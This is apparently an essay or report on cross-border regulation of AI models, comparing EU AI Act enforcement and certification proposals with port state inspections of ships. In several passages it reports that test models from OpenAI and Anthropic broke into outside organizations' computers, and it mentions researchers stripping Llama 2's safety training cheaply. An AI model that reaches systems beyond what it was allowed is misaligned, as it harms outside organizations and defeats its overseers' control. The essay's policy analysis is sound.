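|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Italy, March 31 to April 28, 2023 | Order from the privacy regulator | Returned with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to training |
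| Google's Bard chatbot | EU, until July 2023 | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator | Launched with extra privacy controls |
| Meta AI assistant | EU, until March 2025 | Irish regulator's objection to training on users' posts | Launched with fewer features |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | EU, until March 2025 | EU competition rules, according to Apple | Launched |
| Meta's Llama models that can read images | EU, from September 2024 | "Unpredictable" regulation, according to Meta | Exclusion still in Llama 4's terms in April 2025 |

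These decisions were about privacy and competition law more than AI safety. They show that withholding a product can be temporary and does not necessarily end a company's liability. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for only four weeks, and in December 2024 the Italian regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for privacy violations. OpenAI said it would appeal.

Withdrawing from a market differs from regulatory arbitrage because the company gives up its customers there, as OpenAI did in Italy. In 2010 Google stopped censoring search results on its mainland China site and redirected users to its Hong Kong site, where Chinese censorship law did not apply. This was attempted arbitrage, because Google still hoped to serve mainland users, but it became a withdrawal in practice as China blocked the service.

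Lancieri and colleagues say that withdrawal protects a country's rules and its residents but can deprive them of the latest technology. Withdrawal can also be a form of pressure. Apple's customers in France noticed that they had paid for a phone without its newest features, and some presumably blamed the EU. A delay is therefore weak evidence of how burdensome a rule is, since the company may have had commercial or political reasons to wait. Meta's Llama models are the exception to the loss of access, because Europeans could still get copies even though Meta withheld the models from Europe.

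### How a model spreads after publication

Publishing one model can involve several countries, as it did with Stable Diffusion. German researchers trained the first version on Amazon servers that an English company paid for, using the German list of links. The research group in Munich published the weights on the American hosting site Hugging Face in August 2022, and by October users had downloaded the model more than 200,000 times. It needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it could run on a good home computer without an internet connection. Expert users could also train it further on their own pictures.

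This division of labor affected who was legally responsible. The High Court held that Stability was not directly liable for the release of the first version on the Munich group's pages, even though Stability had helped develop and fund the model and linked to it from its website. The court treated those links as information about where to find the model. Stability was responsible for the later versions that it published itself, and the judge accepted that Britons may have downloaded these millions of times.

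Stability has since retired every version at issue in the case, but that affects only the copies it controls. Runway, a New York company that had released version 1.5, deleted its page for the model from Hugging Face in 2024, but other users had kept copies and soon reposted one there. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but within about a week someone had shared them on a public forum as a torrent, a file that users pass directly to one another.

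Users can also remove a developer's safeguards. In 2023 Palisade Research undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The version people use may therefore lack safeguards that the developer's country required before publication.

### Who still has legal duties

The developer still has duties if a regulator can reach it. The AI Act exempts many open-source models from some documentation requirements, but their developers must still have a copyright policy. A regulator can fine a developer with European offices or revenue and demand changes to its next release. It has little power over a developer with neither, and it cannot make either one recall copies that users have already saved.

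Under EU law, Hugging Face and other hosts must act when someone notifies them of illegal content, but they have no general duty to check every file. If a host removes a model after a complaint, copies on other sites are unaffected, and a torrent has no central host to complain to.

Cloud providers' duties depend on what they sell. A company that offers a published model as an online service has customers, servers and usually a local office, so privacy and consumer law can apply to it much as they would to the original developer. But a company that only rents out chips may not know which model a customer runs on them. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have required such companies to know something about their largest customers.

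Business users are easier to regulate. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that even small countries can enforce their rules on local companies that build products with foreign models, because they can punish those companies without another government's help. They also expect these companies to have many competitors, some of which will report rivals that break the rules. A German bank that uses a downloaded Chinese model to assess loan applications must still obey German privacy and discrimination law. But Hacker and colleagues accept that business users cannot fix every risk in a model. The bank can test its loan decisions for bias but cannot stop others from using the same weights to write malicious software.

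Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Retraining a model to remove its safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. A company that does this has no duty as a developer to test the altered model, though it may have other duties if it uses the model in a regulated product.

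Private individuals are the hardest to regulate. The AI Act does not cover people who use a model for personal, nonprofessional purposes. Using a model for fraud is still a crime, but the police have to find the person who did it. If an anonymous user alters a model and runs it at home, nobody can in practice enforce a duty to test the altered model or keep its safeguards.

### Attempts to limit models by country

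The license for Llama 3.2's image-reading models, which Meta released in September 2024, granted no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. This exclusion did not apply to people using another company's product that contained the models. In April 2025 Meta applied the same exclusion to Llama 4, whose models could all read images. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, went further with some of its Hunyuan models, whose license does not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea.

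Hugging Face enforced Meta's restriction by refusing requests from the EU on Meta's official pages for the Llama 3.2 image models. But other users had uploaded converted copies to the same website without that check. A European researcher could download one in minutes, though using it would break the license. A large European company would be more careful, since Meta could sue it. The restriction therefore mostly affected people already inclined to comply.

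Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes responsible as the model's developer. This gives companies with lawyers another reason to avoid the model, but does little to deter individuals who only want to run it at home.

Meta's exclusion of Europe is hard to classify as either withdrawal or arbitrage. Meta gave up official distribution there, though it lost few direct sales because the weights were free. The product remained available in Europe, and Meta could still benefit if European programmers found uses or improvements for it. But Meta had announced the exclusion openly, and no activity moved to another country.

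Governments have had similar difficulties with DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that published its R1 model in January 2025. When Italy's privacy regulator asked how DeepSeek handled Italians' data, the companies behind it replied that they did not operate in Italy and were not subject to European law. On January 30 the regulator ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea suspended new downloads in February, then allowed them again in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy practices. Australia, Taiwan and several American states banned the app from government devices.

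These measures restricted the app, but none removed the weights from the internet. DeepSeek had published R1 under a license that lets anyone use, alter and sell it. Within about a week, Hugging Face's users had made more than 500 modified versions. Microsoft began offering R1 on its cloud the day before Italy's order, and the American company Perplexity soon released a version retrained to answer questions that Chinese censorship forbids.

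Leaving the weights alone made sense because the Italian and South Korean regulators were worried about personal data going to China, and a copy of the model on a Microsoft server or a home computer does not have to send anything there. Microsoft has forbidden its own employees to use the DeepSeek app while selling access to the model. If the danger were in the model itself, such as an ability to help make weapons, banning the app would achieve very little.

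A government could instead prohibit possessing or downloading a model's weights. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China. It carried prison terms of up to 20 years, and its wording was broad enough to cover downloading DeepSeek's weights. Congress did not pass it. Such a law would probably deter companies and universities, but to enforce it against individuals, the government would have to monitor what people download.

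Hosts can also choose to block users in particular countries. Civitai, a website for sharing image models, many of them based on Stable Diffusion, withdrew from Britain in July 2025, saying it could not afford to comply with the country's Online Safety Act. This made many specialized models less convenient to find, but British users could still disguise their location with a virtual private network, use other websites or run models they had already saved. China's blocking of Hugging Face, an American host, has had even less effect on supply, because Chinese developers publish on domestic sites and users have set up mirrors of Hugging Face.

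### A downloaded model compared with a ship

Port inspections work because ships have to keep returning to port, whereas a downloaded model never has to return to its developer or cross a border again. An inspector can examine the model only before publication, and only if the developer or its government allows it.

Detaining a ship takes it out of use, but deleting a model from one server leaves every other copy working. Inspectors can also trace a ship by its IMO number even if its flag changes. A model file's digital fingerprint can identify exact copies, but it changes if someone alters a single weight, and nobody has to report the alteration.

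A ship in the shadow fleet has a captain, a crew and an owner, even if the owner is well hidden, and someone can board the ship if it breaks down off Malta. A published model may have no comparable operator. Its developer may have closed or moved on to other work, the person who removed its safeguards may be anonymous, and its user may have no contact with either.

This problem is smaller for the most capable models because they need more hardware. DeepSeek's full R1 has 671 billion parameters and, as published, needs roughly 670 gigabytes of memory, more than eight H100 chips can hold. Running it at useful speed for many people requires a data center, which a government can trace through its owner, landlord or electricity bill. Smaller models can run undetected on a laptop, and they keep improving, so a regulator that relies on finding the hardware will be able to monitor a shrinking share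 of what published models can do.

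## What market-access conditions modeled on port inspections would do

Regulators can set terms for a company that wants to sell to their residents, even though they cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. A market-access condition is a rule that a foreign product or supplier must meet before it may serve a country's customers. Port state control works this way. An owner can register a ship in any country that will accept it, but the ship must meet international safety rules to unload in Rotterdam. An AI equivalent would check a model when its developer offers it to customers, regardless of where the developer is incorporated or where it trained the model.

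### The parts of a port inspection

Port inspections depend on six things, and AI regulators already have some of them.

| Part | Ships | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | International conventions | No treaty, only national and EU laws |
| Point of entry | The port | The first offer of the model to local customers |
| Inspector | Officials with no commercial interest in the ship | In the EU, the Commission's AI Office and outside experts |
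| Grounds for detention | A defect that is clearly hazardous | In the EU, a breach of the AI Act or a serious risk of large-scale harm |
| Shared record | The THETIS database and the IMO number | No common database of inspection results |
| Ban | Exclusion from every port in the region | In the EU, an order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The lack of a shared AI treaty matters most, because an AI regulator can enforce only what its own legislature has passed. A Spanish inspector who detains a Panamanian ship, by contrast, is usually enforcing conventions that Panama has also joined, so the owner cannot easily complain of Spanish interference. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes an international network that includes the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea and is developing shared methods for evaluating models. These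 methods would let one government use another's test results, but governments would still have to agree on how safe a model must be.

A model also changes more often than a ship does. A closed model enters a market at a recognizable point, because customers need an account, a contract or an app, but the developer can alter the model the next day. A regulator that checked only the launch version would be like a port that inspected a ship once and let the owner replace the engine at sea. The regulator would have to define what counts as a large change and check the model again after each one.

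A detained ship may leave once its owner has repaired the defect, and an inspector can usually see whether a fire pump works. If a regulator withdraws a chatbot for helping people break into computer networks, it needs a way to tell when the developer has fixed the problem. Tests of AI models are less settled than tests of pumps, and Christoph thinks few independent experts can evaluate frontier models.

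### The EU's powers over foreign developers

The closest existing law is the EU's AI Act. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, apply to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Singapore and kept its European customers would have the same duties under the Act as before.

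All these developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

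A developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorized representative inside it before putting a general-purpose model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documents, answers the AI Office's questions, and must resign if the developer breaks its duties. Open-source developers are exempt unless their model falls into the high-risk group, either because it exceeds 10^25 operations or because the Commission places it there. The rule gives the regulator a contact inside the EU, and a company with a named representative would find it hard to claim that it does not operate there, as the companies behind DeepSeek claimed in Italy. But the representative may have few assets beyond its files, so the regulator's main leverage is still the developer's wish to sell in the EU.

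The Commission can increase the pressure in stages, which Christoph sets out from the text of the Act:

1. It can demand documents and information, including technical documentation and summaries of training data.
2. It can evaluate the model if the information is insufficient, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk. It can appoint experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
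3. It can require the developer to comply or reduce a risk. In the most extreme case, it can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Commission may talk to the developer before evaluating a model or issuing an order, and can make any promises the developer offers legally binding. EU competition officials settle many cases in a similar way. A port does something comparable when it lets a damaged ship sail to an agreed repair yard.

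Fines for these developers can reach 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and would be $600 million for the hypothetical developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue. A move that saved the hypothetical developer $50 million would be worth up to an 8.3 percent risk of the maximum fine, but only up to a 0.2 percent risk of exclusion. The power to withdraw a model is therefore a much stronger deterrent than the fine, as long as developers believe the Commission would use it.

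The Act also avoids the uneven enforcement of the EU's privacy law, which 27 national authorities apply with different budgets and levels of commitment. The Commission itself enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so a developer can't settle in a lenient member state to get weaker enforcement. Port states needed a "fair share" rule to address the same problem.

National authorities still enforce much of the rest of the Act, an arrangement that Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls a hybrid model. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. A company looking for the equivalent of a port with lax inspections might find one more easily where national authorities enforce the rules, as with hiring software or medical devices, than under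 the rules on frontier models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. The amendments that postponed the Act's high-risk rules did not change this date. They gave high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2, 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives August 2, 2027, as the general deadline for older general-purpose models.

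Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's law firm represents foreign developers in the EU, so it has direct knowledge of the requests and a commercial interest in developers taking them seriously. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies around the world and mostly concerned safety and copyright. They are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation.

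On September 11 a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that it had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

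No fine or model withdrawal under these powers had become public by early December. The Commission was still working on its procedure for fines in October. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. That would give a slow investigator more time, but a developer releases several generations of models in ten years.

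Four months is too short to call the law a failure. The Commission opened its first cases under the Digital Services Act, its law for large online platforms, within months of the rules taking effect, and none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks platforms still took that act more seriously because they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. But shipowners know the threat of a ban is real because European ports ban a few ships every year, while developers have not yet seen the Commission recall a model.

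Staffing is a more lasting problem. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more. An advocacy group that Christoph cites recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. Only a few companies make frontier models, so the Office doesn't need to match the more than 16,000 inspections that ports carried out in 2025, but it does need people who can tell whether those companies' answers are true. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three research and advocacy groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them.

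### Why the Paris ratings would not work for AI

Inspecting every model is laborious, so a regulator might want to rate countries, as the Paris MoU does, and concentrate on models from those with poor ratings. The Paris formula needs at least 30 inspections in three years, and even then it provides little information about a small flag. Flags with about 35 inspections have reached the White List only if inspectors detained none of their ships. A single detention would put such a flag on the Grey List with a rate of 2.9 percent, which is lower than the Marshall Islands' rate. It would stay there with up to five detentions, a rate of 14 percent.

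Few countries have enough frontier models for even a rating this rough. Hacker and colleagues point out that the companies building the most advanced models are mainly in the United States, China and France. The United States and perhaps China might reach 30 inspections in three years, but a country with only one or two developers probably would not.

Such small numbers would make a country's inspection record unreliable. Suppose that a country's developers release six models in three years. If each model has a 7 percent chance of failing an inspection, which exactly meets the Paris yardstick, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.93^6, or 35 percent, so the country would often look bad. If each model had a 20 percent chance of failing, the country would still have a perfect record 26 percent of the time (0.8^6).

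A regulator could reach 30 inspections by inspecting each model repeatedly, but this would add less information than it seems to. Thousands of owners use Liberia's flag, so inspections across their ships provide some evidence of how well Liberia supervises them. A country's frontier models may come from two or three companies, and five inspections of one company's models would mostly provide evidence about that company, not the country's supervision.

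Ratings would therefore have to be based on audits of regulators or companies. An auditor could ask whether a country's regulator has the legal power, staff and expertise to stop a dangerous release, and whether it has ever done so. There are so few developers that a regulator could publish each one's record by name. The Paris MoU already includes the operating company's record in a ship's risk profile.

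### Certifying countries instead of models

The most detailed proposal for auditing countries comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They call it jurisdictional certification. Governments would have an international body certify countries' oversight of AI, and would restrict trade with countries that failed. The plan covers civilian AI only, and has six steps:

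1. Countries with leading AI industries set up their own regulators, with licenses and liability rules, and help other countries to do the same.
2. A group of governments creates an International AI Organization, which writes minimum standards together with national regulators.
3. The organization audits each country to see whether it has put the standards into law and can enforce them. It certifies the countries that pass.
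4. Participating countries refuse to import products if AI from an uncertified country went into them.
5. They also refuse to export AI chips and other important inputs to uncertified countries.
6. In a stricter version, a country has to adopt these trade restrictions itself in order to be certified.

Trager and colleagues suggest that each country should license large models, the companies that train them, and large data centers. Their example threshold for a model is 10^24 operations, which now looks low compared with the EU's and California's thresholds, though they expected regulators to adjust it.

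International agreements are often weak because punishing a country that breaks the rules burdens whoever does it, so each government would prefer to leave the job to another. The stricter version addresses this by making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a government that fails to enforce loses its own access to the market. Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could collapse quickly if one of the largest markets left, because other countries might then decide that certification was no longer worth the trouble.

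The design comes from shipping, aviation and finance. The IMO audits how well its member states carry out its rules but has no power to punish them, and leaves enforcement to ports. The UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, audits countries' safety oversight, and the US Federal Aviation Administration runs its own assessments. If a country falls short, the US agency can keep that country's airlines out of the United States. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force assesses countries' rules against money laundering and puts the weakest on a grey or a black list. It examines both whether the rules exist on paper and whether they achieve 11 practical outcomes.

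The record of these bodies is encouraging but hard to interpret. Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers grew several thousandfold. Aircraft, engines and radar also improved enormously, so the audits can explain only part of the gain in safety. The share of countries complying with the financial task force's recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, but nobody can measure money laundering well enough to know whether it fell.

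One clear advantage of certification over international inspection is that each country's own regulator would examine its companies, so an American developer would not have to open its systems to Chinese officials, or a Chinese developer to American ones. Trager and colleagues expect both governments to insist on this. But other countries would have to trust the audit, much as ports would have to trust Panama if they could read its files but never board its ships.

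The import rule would be the hardest part of the proposal to enforce because it depends on where a developer trained the AI behind a product, which the finished product rarely shows. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used a chatbot from an uncertified country to design a car's brakes. Trager and colleagues point to digital marks and to the paper trails that timber companies use to show where their wood was cut. These might work for a model that a company sells as a service, but requiring them for every product made with the help of AI would be very burdensome.

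The place of training would also function like a flag. A developer could rent chips in a certified country for the final training run and do the rest of its work elsewhere, much as a shipowner can form a company in the flag state. The certified country's regulator would need enough contact with the developer to know about its work, which the "genuine link" requirement was supposed to ensure for ships.

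### Customer checks by cloud providers

Data centers are much easier to find than models, which makes their operators useful to a regulator. Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, operators with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would have to account for every chip they bought, protect their customers' models from theft, and refuse to serve unlicensed developers. They would also have to report customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes. An operator that broke these rules could lose its license.

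A developer could evade a simple size limit by dividing a training run among several providers, but a regulator that received reports from all of them could add the parts together. The American chip rule of November 2026 already gives data centers a reason to find out who owns their customers. Safety checks would also require them to ask what those customers are training.

Checks by cloud providers have two serious limits. First, the Paris MoU bars inspectors from having a commercial interest in the ships they inspect, but a cloud provider earns money from the customer it is supposed to report, so the penalties for not reporting would have to outweigh the loss of a good client. Second, a developer that owns its data centers, as Google and xAI do, has no outside provider to report it. The checks are therefore best at finding unknown or foreign developers who rent, and would add little to what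 governments can already learn about the largest American companies.

### Countries that only use AI

Most countries, which Hacker and colleagues call deployer states, have no frontier developer to license and no large market to close to foreign developers. They can regulate local businesses that use foreign models, but changing what OpenAI or DeepSeek does abroad is much harder. Only a handful of governments, which Hacker and colleagues call "regulatory oligarchs", are powerful enough to enforce their rules in other countries.

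A small country acting alone has little leverage over a developer. Suppose meeting the country's conditions costs the developer $100 million a year, and it earns $50 million a year there. It will leave. If twenty such countries adopt the same conditions, the developer can earn $1 billion for the same $100 million, and will probably comply. The countries must accept the same tests and paperwork, because meeting twenty slightly different sets of conditions could cost the developer more than it would earn in all twenty countries.

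Hacker and colleagues therefore recommend forming coalitions in the bodies that write international technical standards, where each national member usually has one vote. These standards can acquire legal force because the AI Act presumes that a company meets its duties under the Act if it follows the recognized standards covering them. Governments could also buy AI systems together and negotiate terms as a large customer. Hacker and colleagues admit that most coalitions would struggle to match the EU, and a vote in a standards body is of little use to a country that cannot afford to send an expert.

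Small countries also lack inspectors. Under the certification plan, the international organization would monitor companies directly for any country that asked, and the country would keep the power to punish them. This would cost less than building a new agency, and a small host could less easily claim that it was unable to supervise its data centers. It would not help if the host did not want to supervise them, as with Liberia, which could always have used its registry fees to hire inspectors.

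### How far the conditions would reach

Market-access conditions should work best on developers that sell access to closed models. These companies need customers, payments and usually a local office, and moving their headquarters would not change their duties. Some residents would get around a ban by disguising their location, but hospitals and banks would not, and businesses provide much of the revenue. The main exceptions are small developers that would lose little if a regulator shut them out of the stricter market, because they earn almost nothing there.

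Market-access conditions would only partly reach computing done abroad. If a developer trains a model in Johor, Malaysia, and sells it in Paris, the European Commission can ask how the developer trained the model and test the result. But some dangers arise at the data center, such as thieves copying the weights because security is poor, and European officials cannot enter a data center in Malaysia. Chip licenses and reports from cloud providers would cover part of this gap. The Commission would have no power over a developer that never sells in the EU.

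Experiments on the public in another jurisdiction would be only slightly easier to control. When Uber took its self-driving cars to Arizona, California could not protect pedestrians in Tempe, but it could have made crash reports from every state a condition of the permit that Uber later wanted. A company that hopes to return to a stricter market has a reason to act responsibly elsewhere if its regulators require the company to report what it did there.

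Market-access conditions would have little effect on models whose weights have been published, because a recall order would remove the official copy and leave the others. The conditions might even give some developers a reason to publish their weights and earn money elsewhere, although a developer that gives away its best model also gives up much of the income that paid for it.

### Models that never go on sale

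Internal deployment is the largest gap in market-access conditions. A model that a company uses only internally is like a ship that never calls at a foreign port. Other governments have no sale to attach a condition to.

The AI Act mostly follows this logic. It does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also suggests that a model is not on the market if its developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The EU's code of practice asks developers to consider risks throughout a model's life, including during development. That helps with models eventually sold in Europe, but the code probably does not cover models that the developer never intends to sell there.

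Unreleased models can still harm people outside the company developing them. OpenAI was testing the models that hacked Hugging Face, and in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained access to three outside organizations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says it is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from testing. If it does not, the AI Office could punish a developer for documenting a chatbot poorly but have no power over an attack by an unreleased model.

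Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the incidents, but in both it depended on the companies to disclose them. According to a report carried by Euronext, Commission officials said both companies had told them privately before the news became public. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

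Anthropic's Mythos had already shown how little influence a regulator has before a general release. The model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and in spring 2026 the company made it available only to selected organizations. LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the AI Office's director told members of the European Parliament in May that talks with Anthropic had not produced access. Anthropic agreed to provide it the following month, according to Stan. The Commission's powers had not yet taken effect, so it might do better next time. But some outsiders were already using Mythos. The Commission would have had an even weaker claim to see a model used only inside the company, and it might not have known that such a model existed.

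The developer's home government is best placed to fill this gap, as a flag state is for a ship on the high seas. California already requires large frontier developers to report on catastrophic risks from internal use, but it relies on the companies' own assessments. Cloud providers' reports could at least reveal that a large training run had taken place. People who work with developers can also report violations to the AI Office through a secure channel, and employees may be the only people outside management who know how a company uses an unreleased model.

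Foreign governments could go further by attaching conditions to the company instead of the product. The EU could, for example, let a developer sell its chatbot only if it reported serious incidents involving any of its models, released or not. Port inspectors similarly consider an owner's other ships when they calculate a ship's risk profile. The condition would work only for developers that sell something in Europe, and the Commission would have trouble checking the reports. It would also considerably extend European power over what American companies do in America.

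### Protectionism, lost products and retaliation

A government could use safety conditions as an excuse to keep out foreign competitors. Shipping gives some reason to worry, since China appears to have increased inspections of Panamanian ships after a Panamanian court ruled against a Hong Kong port company. Trager and colleagues reply that trade law limits such abuse. World Trade Organization rules allow countries to restrict trade to protect life and health, but not to discriminate arbitrarily. The organization's panels consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim.

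Trager and colleagues think their restrictions would pass this test if they followed international standards and actually reduced the risks. But nobody has yet agreed on such standards for frontier models. Until then, a government's best defense is to treat its own companies the same way as foreign ones. The AI Act, for example, does not exempt the French developer Mistral from the duties it imposes on OpenAI. Governments could also easily copy a safeguard from the ports' rules by publishing the reasons for a detention and letting the owner appeal.

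Residents may also lose useful products. The loss could be serious for a model like Mythos, because the ability that lets criminals attack a hospital's network also lets the hospital find its weaknesses first. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model for this kind of defensive work. If the EU withdrew such a model, European defenders would lose it while attackers elsewhere might keep it. That risk is a good reason to use the milder powers first and to let vetted security teams keep access during a suspension. The case against having the power to withdraw a model at all is weaker, since developers have less incentive to repair a product that no regulator can remove.

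Retaliation is harder to answer. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A trade war could do Europe far more harm than any single unsafe product. A coalition would spread the risk, and the EU has been seeking wider agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. According to Uuk, European officials hope that the Democratic victory in the November 2026 congressional elections will make a global agreement more likely, though the president still controls most of the tools of retaliation.

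Port inspections were possible because the European countries that signed the Paris agreement in 1982 were much stronger than Liberia and Panama, which needed access to their ports and could do little to punish them. In AI the balance of power is reversed, because most frontier developers are American and the United States also controls much of the supply of advanced chips. If the United States refused to join a certification scheme, the members would have to choose between excluding most of the world's best models and exempting the country that produced them.
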